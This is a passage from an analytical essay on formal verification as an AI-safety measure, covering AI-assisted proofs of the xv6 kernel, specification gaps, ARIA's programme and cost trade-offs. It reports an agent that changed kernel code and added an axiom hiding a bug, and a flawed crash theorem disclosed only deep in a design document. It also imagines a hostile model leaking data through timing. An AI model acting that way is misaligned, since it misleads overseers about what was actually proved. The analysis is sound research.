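Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software, and think most of it doesn't need verifying. They would start with the parts that other software depends on for protection, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography. The reasoning behind the strict tier is similar. Labour was one constraint, since they cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in verification methods worldwide.

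### How AI has changed the cost

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe using many Claude agents to help verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at MIT, whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting computers cost extra. Even if both researchers worked every day, their labour came to 204 days, which is less than one person-year, while seL4's proof took 11 person-years.

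The comparison is rough because the proofs cover different things. The proof for xv6 doesn't rule out one program spying on another, which seL4's can, and it doesn't guarantee that the system will ever produce any output. But xv6 was harder to verify in one way, since nobody had designed it to be verified. Fisher and colleagues had advised against trying to verify existing code.

AI also made the proof easier to maintain. The proof concerns the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so a small change to the source code can break it in many places. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times, and a typical repair took an agent 35 minutes. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of the processor. The bug in the model allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another had deleted.

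The two researchers still had to type 6,058 prompts, totalling about 160,000 words. The agents were good at writing proofs once someone had clearly stated what to prove, but poor at choosing useful concepts. For example, they tried to reason about the file system as raw blocks on a disk, and could not finish until the researchers made them define files and directories.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented in 2026, describes a system that proves up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. People had already written the theorem statements, so the system only had to find the proofs.

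The cost of unverified code has fallen even faster. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. He notes that nobody was formally verifying the result. CompCert, a verified compiler, took three person-years to build before such agents existed.

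The largest AI-written proofs are in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant for the same task, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Using only three personal Claude subscriptions, agents wrote a computer-checked proof of another major result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads a public leaderboard, run by Lean, of AI systems on hard problems of this kind, with 264 solved.

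### Why mathematics is the easier case

Fermat's Last Theorem is the one-line statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone could prove it. A program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's main mathematical library, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People can therefore know what was proved without reading the proof's 13 million lines.

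The main theorem about xv6 is much harder to read. It specifies which outputs may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, and stating it takes about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model. Anyone who wanted to know exactly what the researchers proved would have to read more lines than the kernel contains. Other projects can reuse the processor model, which spreads that effort, but every new program needs its own specification.

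Software also has to run on a real machine, which may not match the model used in a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the computer with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, the model's disk handled requests in the order they arrived, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and revised the proofs. Unlike a proof of Fermat's theorem, a proof about software may need to be redone when the hardware changes.

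### A proof of the wrong specification

A program can have a valid proof and still not do what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping a single 2 or dropping both. A proof can establish which of these the program does, but only the user can say which they meant.

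Experts can miss such gaps. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, yet a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. One of lean-zip's main theorems, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, has a similar weakness, because it would also be true of a program that never compressed anything.

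Lahiri describes a way to find some of these mistakes before anyone writes the program. Engineers take an input and its correct output, change the output, and check whether the specification rejects it. For the dose limiter, a reading of 180 with half a unit active gives a ceiling of 1.3, so the correct dose for a proposal of 1 unit is 1. If the engineers change that dose to 0, the specification still accepts it, so a pump that never delivers insulin would satisfy the specification. The engineers could add a third condition, that any proposal from zero up to the ceiling must pass unchanged. Changing outputs this way only catches errors that the examples expose.

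AI can help users find the right examples. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. Specifications for the strict tier also have to satisfy people who never see them, such as the patients who will wear the pump.

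The xv6 project had a more serious gap. Its agents had proved a theorem about the file system surviving power failures, but the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover real crashes. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished, and then had to fix the theorem. Another time, an agent struggling with a proof changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. A list of axioms would reveal that problem, but someone has to read the theorem to find the faulty assumption about the disk.

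The researchers' main protection was to prove one theorem about the whole system. If an agent wrote a bad specification for one function, the proofs of other functions that relied on it would usually fail, so people could concentrate on the statement of the final theorem. Writing specifications also helped find bugs. When the researchers specified the command that stops a program, they discovered that one invalid request would kill an unrelated program started later.

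These protections work less well if the model has hidden aims. A human programmer usually respects obvious wishes that nobody wrote down, but a hostile model could write code that meets every written condition and still leaks a patient's data through the timing of its messages. Engineers can read both the code and the proof for a dose limiter of a few lines. They couldn't read all the code in a 100,000-line program, so its specification would have to forbid every important kind of harm.

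### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) accepts that proofs can make software more reliable, but doubts that they can guarantee what happens in the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would raise the success rate from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

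Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Engineers would also need detailed initial measurements of the body. Even if someone proved that a DNA-making machine was safe, a buyer would still have to confirm that their machine was the one described in the proof.

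One commenter on the essay objected that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies, and that the proposals were for narrower guarantees, such as that a machine can't make certain pathogens. The correction is fair, and the narrower guarantee is worth having, but a machine that blocks only listed pathogens could still make a new one.

Dickson criticized a paper by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, among others. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems to be provably safe instead of having to verify existing ones. He wants untrusted AI to supply designs with proofs, and trusted systems to use only the designs that pass a check. His main goal is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI.

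Another commenter pointed out that proving a program secure is very different from proving it harmless to everything else. Suppose a series of ordinary requests would trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world. To prove that a program never sends those requests, engineers would need a specification that covers every such bug. This objection has held up best, and it limits the approach to products with a well-defined job, such as a kernel or a dose limiter. It also means engineers can't guarantee that an agent with free access to the internet is harmless.

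Dickson's forecast has been less accurate. He expected AI to give major help with verification only once it was far beyond human ability, if at all, and the xv6 project is already evidence against that. But he accepted that AI would probably get better at finding proofs, and thought the main difficulty would be modelling and specification. The xv6 researchers had to intervene most in the specifications and the concepts behind them, so he was partly right.

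His point about matching a proof to a product can be answered well for software. The xv6 theorem concerns the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so an inspector can compare them with the bytes on a machine. Comparing a chip with its design is harder.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with David Dalrymple as director. The original plan was for researchers to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The results would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified *gatekeepers*, which would check its outputs before they took effect.

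ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but it dropped that plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant, so ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the £18 million set aside for it into open-source tools that any AI model could use to build and check proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids, waterworks and air traffic control.

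The programme then replaced its political aim too. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, wrote a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will instead help society to withstand the effects of advanced AI. It will begin with cybersecurity, because AI is making attacks easier and HACMS showed that verified software can resist them. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow, though the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

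Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. A firewall and the messages it handles are both digital, so engineers can describe them far more completely than they can a human body, and most of Dickson's objections about physics and biology don't apply. But the shift to cybersecurity weakens the programme's connection with a compulsory strict tier. A verified firewall can protect a power station from a hostile model outside, but it can't stop the operator from installing a general-purpose model in the control room. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to develop verified software, but rejects this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

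Ammann does not treat proof-checking as a complete answer to untrustworthy models either. She expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The programme is also funding research into how people affected by a system could agree on which risks are acceptable. She writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

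## Whether a limited requirement answers the competitiveness objection

The proposal's fourth premise is that a firm or a country can bear the cost of the strict tier without losing to its rivals. Suppose the uses in the tier account for 5 percent of the economic value of AI, and the requirement destroys 40 percent of that value through extra engineering, later releases and weaker performance. The total loss is

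0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2 percent.

Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If every AI system had to meet the same requirement, the loss would be 40 percent, 20 times the loss under the limited requirement.

The loss depends heavily on the size of the tier. If a single death counts as irreversible, the tier might cover 30 percent of AI's value, and the loss would be 12 percent. But the calculation leaves out the accidents that the requirement prevents. If those would have cost 1 percent of AI's value, a 2 percent loss would be a net loss of 1 percent for society. A firm may still object, because it pays for the proof while others get most of the safety benefit.

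Rules that bind every supplier in a market help answer the competitiveness objection. If one maker of insulin pumps pays for a proof and another doesn't, the first loses sales. If the regulator demands the proof from everyone who sells pumps in the country, including importers, patients and hospitals pay more for pumps, but no maker gains by skipping the proof. Airbus and Boeing both have to certify their flight software to the same standard, and they compete on other things.

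Small firms remain at a disadvantage because a proof costs about the same no matter how many pumps a firm sells. A $20 million proof adds $200 to the cost of each pump for a firm that sells 100,000 of them, and $10,000 for a firm that sells 2,000. Small firms would probably have to buy a verified limiter from a shared supplier.

The proposal answers the commercial form of the objection fairly well within one market. The objection also has a military form, in which a country loses power to a rival it can't regulate, and a humanitarian form, in which people die because a rule kept out a trained model that would have saved them.

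### Contests decided inside the strict tier

The 2 percent is an average over all uses of AI, and the outcome of a war may not depend on the average. Weapons, cyber defence and AI research could make up a small share of AI's value and still decide which side wins.

Call the value of all AI in each of two rival countries 100, of which 5 is in the strict tier. One country adopts the requirement, and its 5 falls to 3. Its total is now 98 against 100, which hardly matters for ordinary business. Economists often model a contest between sides of strength *x* and *y* by giving the first side a probability of winning of

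*x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ),

where *r* measures how decisive an advantage is. If only the strict tier counts and *r* is 1, the careful country's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. If *r* is 5, it falls to 7 percent. When the winner's prize is worth 100, the careful country's expected loss is 12.5 in the first case and about 43 in the second, in addition to the original 2.

AI research is especially difficult for the proposal because a lead in it can grow. Suppose two laboratories start level, and one doubles its models' abilities every year. A requirement slows the other's progress by 40 percent, so it takes 20 months to double them. After five years, the first laboratory's models have improved 32-fold and the second's eightfold. The second is then far behind in every use of AI, including those the proposal doesn't restrict. This example overstates the gap, because progress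 also depends on chips, data and people, which the requirement would not slow. But the concern is no longer remote, because METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

### The American strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), has adopted the military form of the objection as policy. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the armed forces that moving too slowly is riskier than using models with "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

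Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The leaders of seven priority projects must show their progress every month, including how fast they deploy. One project develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth's list of barriers includes testing and certification. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

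The strategy is good evidence of what the department's leaders believe, but Hegseth does not estimate either of the risks he compares. Under the strategy, the board could waive a strict tier for weapons if the department wrote the requirement itself, so only Congress could make it last.

A 30-day schedule rules out any lengthy assessment of each new model. The schedule is easier to reconcile with the division by component, because the proof for a limiter doesn't depend on which model it constrains. Hegseth also orders modular designs, so that suppliers can replace one part of a system without rebuilding the rest. This would suit a system that keeps the same verified limiter while its model changes every few months. The limiter could keep an armed drone inside a set area, or stop it from firing once it loses contact with its operator, but it could not check whether the person the drone is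 aiming at is a soldier.

Assurance can sometimes make a country stronger, since verified software can keep attackers out, as it did in the HACMS tests. Suppose an unverified cyber defence system has a strength of 5 until an enemy breaks into it, when it becomes worthless. A verified system has a strength of 3 and nobody can break into it. If *q* is the chance of a break-in, the verified system is better on average when

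5 × (1 − *q*) < 3,

which means when *q* is above 40 percent. Enemies work hard to break into military systems, so the requirement may cost little in cyber defence and could even help. There is less reason to expect this for a missile that has to react faster than the enemy's.

### China's plans for AI in nuclear power

Governments are also encouraging AI in civil nuclear power, though more cautiously. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) summarises a plan that a Chinese state laboratory presented in July 2026 for an advanced nuclear system called ADANES. AI would be used throughout, from design to maintenance. The plan has five layers, including one for controlling the physical system and one for coordinating AI agents, and it combines data with physics-based models and expert knowledge. Technical director He Yuan says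 this approach should reconcile unpredictable black-box AI with the strict safety requirements of nuclear power. That is still an aim, and the facility that will test ADANES is under construction.

ADANES would have some protection that does not depend on AI. It is *subcritical*, meaning its chain reaction dies out unless a particle accelerator keeps supplying neutrons. A simple verified switch could therefore stop the reaction by turning off the accelerator, whatever a trained model had done. The fuel would still need cooling afterwards.

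The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) sets out official policy for nuclear power more generally. It calls for AI that warns of danger early and traces the causes of incidents, better automatic start-up and shutdown, and robots that work in high radiation. It also identifies black-box algorithms as a problem and supports research on explainable models, but it does not demand a guarantee. In May 2026, the National Energy Administration's *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026) invited companies to run pilot projects in 51 uses of AI across the energy sector.

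Recent practice is more modest. Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) describes helmets that show technicians at the Ningde plant drawings and procedures, unmanned inspections, and a digital model of the plant. None of these puts a trained model in control of a reactor. The United States has similar ambitions. According to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia want to halve reactor development times and operating costs by using AI in design, licensing and operation, with people involved in each workflow.

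Nuclear power is a weak example of a competition in which caution puts a country at a serious disadvantage. A country that builds reactors more slowly pays more for electricity but doesn't lose a war. If it skips safety evidence and a reactor melts down, most of the harm falls on its own people, and public opposition could end its nuclear programme. Rival countries therefore each have their own reason to keep strict requirements for AI that controls reactors.

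### Agreement between rivals

The Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument about human-level general AI. In its view, an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it more than any adversary does, so the advantage of building it first would be very short-lived. The institute expects that governments will adopt standards at home and work together to stop other countries from building such systems once they recognise this.

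This reply to the military form of the objection depends on what governments believe about the danger. Suppose a country that builds the system first gains 100 if it keeps control and loses 900 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of losing control, the expected result is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p* = 100 − 1,000 × *p*.

A government that estimates *p* at 2 percent expects to gain 80 and will build, while one that estimates it at 20 percent expects to lose 100 and will want an agreement. They could share values and still disagree, because nobody knows how to measure *p*. Hegseth's strategy suggests that the US defence department currently sees delay as the greater danger.

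Even governments that fear losing control of AI may not agree to limits on other weapons. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier does terrible harm, but usually not to the country that built it. Shared danger gives governments the most reason to restrict systems that could escape their owners, and little reason to restrict ordinary military AI.

Governments also need a way to tell whether a rival is keeping its promises. Nora Ammann thinks guarantees could help, because each side can check a proof without trusting the other. Suppose two countries agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. Secure chips could record the operations they perform, and the owner could produce a *zero-knowledge proof*, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The rival would learn that the total was within the limit, but not what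 the model was for or how it worked. If the assurance came from behavioural tests instead, the rival would need much more access to the model, and probably to commercial and military secrets.

Such a proof covers only the chips that a country has declared, and it is worthless if someone has tampered with the hardware. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips, for instance by tracking sales and electricity use. Checkable guarantees make an agreement easier to keep once governments want one, but they don't give governments a reason to agree. Ammann has since concluded that timely agreement on verified gatekeepers is less likely, which is partly why Britain's Safeguarded AI programme turned towards cybersecurity.

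### Waymo's safety record

The humanitarian form of the objection would apply even without rivals, because a trained model may do a job better than any assurable design. Driverless taxis provide some of the best evidence. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

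| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports required by US law. For human drivers, it uses police records and official estimates of miles driven, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, since about 32 percent of them are not reported to the police.

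Without that last adjustment, the benchmark for injuries would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 percent instead of 82. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true average could plausibly be as high as about nine, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85 percent.

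The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, did its own comparison of driverless vehicles and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal reports for driverless vehicles and state databases of police-reported crashes for people, and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police so that the two were comparable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the comparison covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222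 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024, and that Austin was an exception to the overall pattern.

The main criticism, made by Hughes (2026) in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is that crash records for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. Someone has to judge which minor bumps a person would have reported, and the answer may differ between cities. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests this as one reason the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. IIHS itself wants the federal government to collect better data.

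Critics can also object that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are better than a careful driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Waymo's comparison also ignores the time of day and includes almost no snow. These are real gaps, but none seems large enough to explain a fall of 80 percent or more in injuries. Jonathan Adkins, who leads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

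The record is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. At an average of 15 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles takes about 18 million hours, but engineers would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that a system meets SIL 3. Waymo also changes its software, and past miles can't reveal a fault introduced by a later update. The company accepts that its crash figures do not show that the cars are "safe enough". It makes that claim in a separate safety case before it releases each new version.

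### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used AI models since June 2025, but they still make the decisions themselves. Google DeepMind's model has been especially good at predicting the paths of storms and has often beaten the center's official forecasts.

Suppose the official five-day hurricane forecast misses by 200 miles on average, and an AI model reduces the error to 140 miles. Officials could then evacuate a shorter stretch of coast, and the storm would surprise fewer people outside it. A strict tier that excluded the model would lose these benefits without gaining a guarantee. The older models simulate a chaotic atmosphere, and nobody can prove a useful limit on their errors either.

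The center's forecasters still decide what to publish, and they can compare the AI's forecast with those of the older models, which simulate the physics. This gives some protection against a storm unlike any in the training data, because the older models are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way as the AI. But when the AI is usually right, a forecaster who overrules it may make the forecast worse.

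### When better performance outweighs a proof

Suppose a country has to choose one system to drive all its cars. Ordinary crashes would kill 2,000 people a year with a trained model and 10,000 with an assurable design, which handles traffic less well. But the assurable design has a proof that the cars cannot all fail at once. The trained model has no such proof, so a faulty update or an attacker might make the whole fleet crash together.

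The trained model saves 8,000 lives in a normal year. If a fleet-wide failure would kill *D* people and has a probability *q* each year, the trained model is better on average as long as

*q* × *D* < 8,000.

The table shows the highest acceptable value of *q* for disasters of different sizes. The last column shows how many disaster-free years a regulator would have to observe to be 95 percent confident that *q* is below that value.

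| Deaths in one disaster | Highest acceptable yearly probability | Disaster-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4 in 100 | 75 |
| 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A fleet of cars probably belongs in the first row. Many engineers would argue that a fleet-wide failure is less likely than 4 percent a year, and if they are right, insisting on proof would kill people. The last row describes losing control of a highly capable general-purpose model. Even a large, well-documented benefit can't make up for a small chance of that disaster, and no practical amount of experience could show that the chance is small enough. Waymo's record strongly supports using trained models in taxis, but not exempting every trained model that performs well.

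The country may not have to choose between the two systems. If it sends each update to 1 percent of the cars first, a faulty one could kill at most about 2,000 people before anyone noticed. The trained model would then be the better choice even with a faulty update every year. An attacker could still reach the whole fleet through the update system, but that system does a narrow job that engineers can specify, so it is a good candidate for an assurable design. The strict tier would cover the update system, and the trained model would still drive the cars.

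Where no such arrangement is available, a regulator could permit a trained model for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for verified systems, which would shut down or switch to a safe mode at the end of a set period unless they passed verification again. In the example, a two-year permit would save 16,000 lives compared with the assurable design. If a fleet-wide failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 200,000 people, the permit would add about 4,000 expected deaths. When the permit expired, the regulator could review the crash record and check whether the assurable design had improved.

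Temporary permits answer much of the humanitarian objection, and part of the commercial one, because a firm can earn money from a product while it works on the proof. But they are hard to end, because after two years millions of people may depend on the trained model, and its maker will ask for more time. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI because the standards were late. A permit also doesn't protect against a disaster in its first week, so it suits the first row of the table much better than the last.

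### When the strict tier covers the most valuable models

The 2 percent estimate assumed that the strict tier covers a small part of the AI economy. That assumption is doubtful if capability defines the tier, because the most capable models are also among the most valuable. If they produced 60 percent of AI's value and assurance cost 40 percent of that, the loss would be 24 percent. But nobody can yet give these models an assurable design, so the requirement would take them off the market, and the loss could be the full 60 percent.

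The share is also likely to grow. In early 2025 the Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI's o3 just below the tier that requires formal proof, and the leading models of late 2026 would fall inside it. A list of fields avoids this problem, because insulin pumps and reactors don't become a larger part of the economy as models improve.

Applying the requirement to every supplier in the market helps less here than it did with pumps. If one country withdraws the most capable models, its AI companies compete on equal terms at home. But its banks, drug makers and software firms compete abroad with companies that use those models, so the disadvantage passes from AI suppliers to their customers.

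The institute answers that society doesn't need the forbidden systems. It expects controllable tools to make roads safer, improve cancer diagnosis and help prevent pandemics, and points to AlphaFold as a narrow system that has already helped develop medicines. This is plausible for some of AI's greatest benefits. But to reduce a 60 percent loss to 2 percent, the tools would have to replace about 97 percent of the lost value. If they replaced 80 percent, the loss would be 12 percent. Much of the commercial appeal of a general-purpose model is that it can do thousands of small jobs for which nobody would build a separate tool.

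Cheaper proof is a better answer for the uses where an assurable design is possible. In the xv6 project, AI agents made it much less work to verify an operating system kernel. If the cost of assurance fell from 40 percent of a product's value to 10 percent, the total loss in the original example would be 0.5 percent. In the contest between two countries, the careful country's strength would be 4.5 instead of 3, and with *r* at 5 its chance of winning would rise from 7 percent to 37 percent. Cheaper proof would answer most of the commercial objection and some of the military one. It would also help patients and passengers who are waiting for a verified product. It doesn't help with a large neural network whose safe behaviour nobody can specify.

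A capability threshold could even make proof more expensive, because the models best at writing proofs are likely to exceed it. A regulator could avoid this by letting developers run such a model in a secure environment, for a limited time, and only to write programs and proofs that a trusted checker can accept or reject. Customers would get the verified programs but not the model. This arrangement resembles Russell's formal oracles. If a quarter of the models' value came from work that a checker can verify, it would reduce the loss from 60 percent to 45 percent. Few countries would accept a loss of that size while their rivals faced no limit, so a capability threshold depends on international agreement far more than a rule for insulin pumps does.
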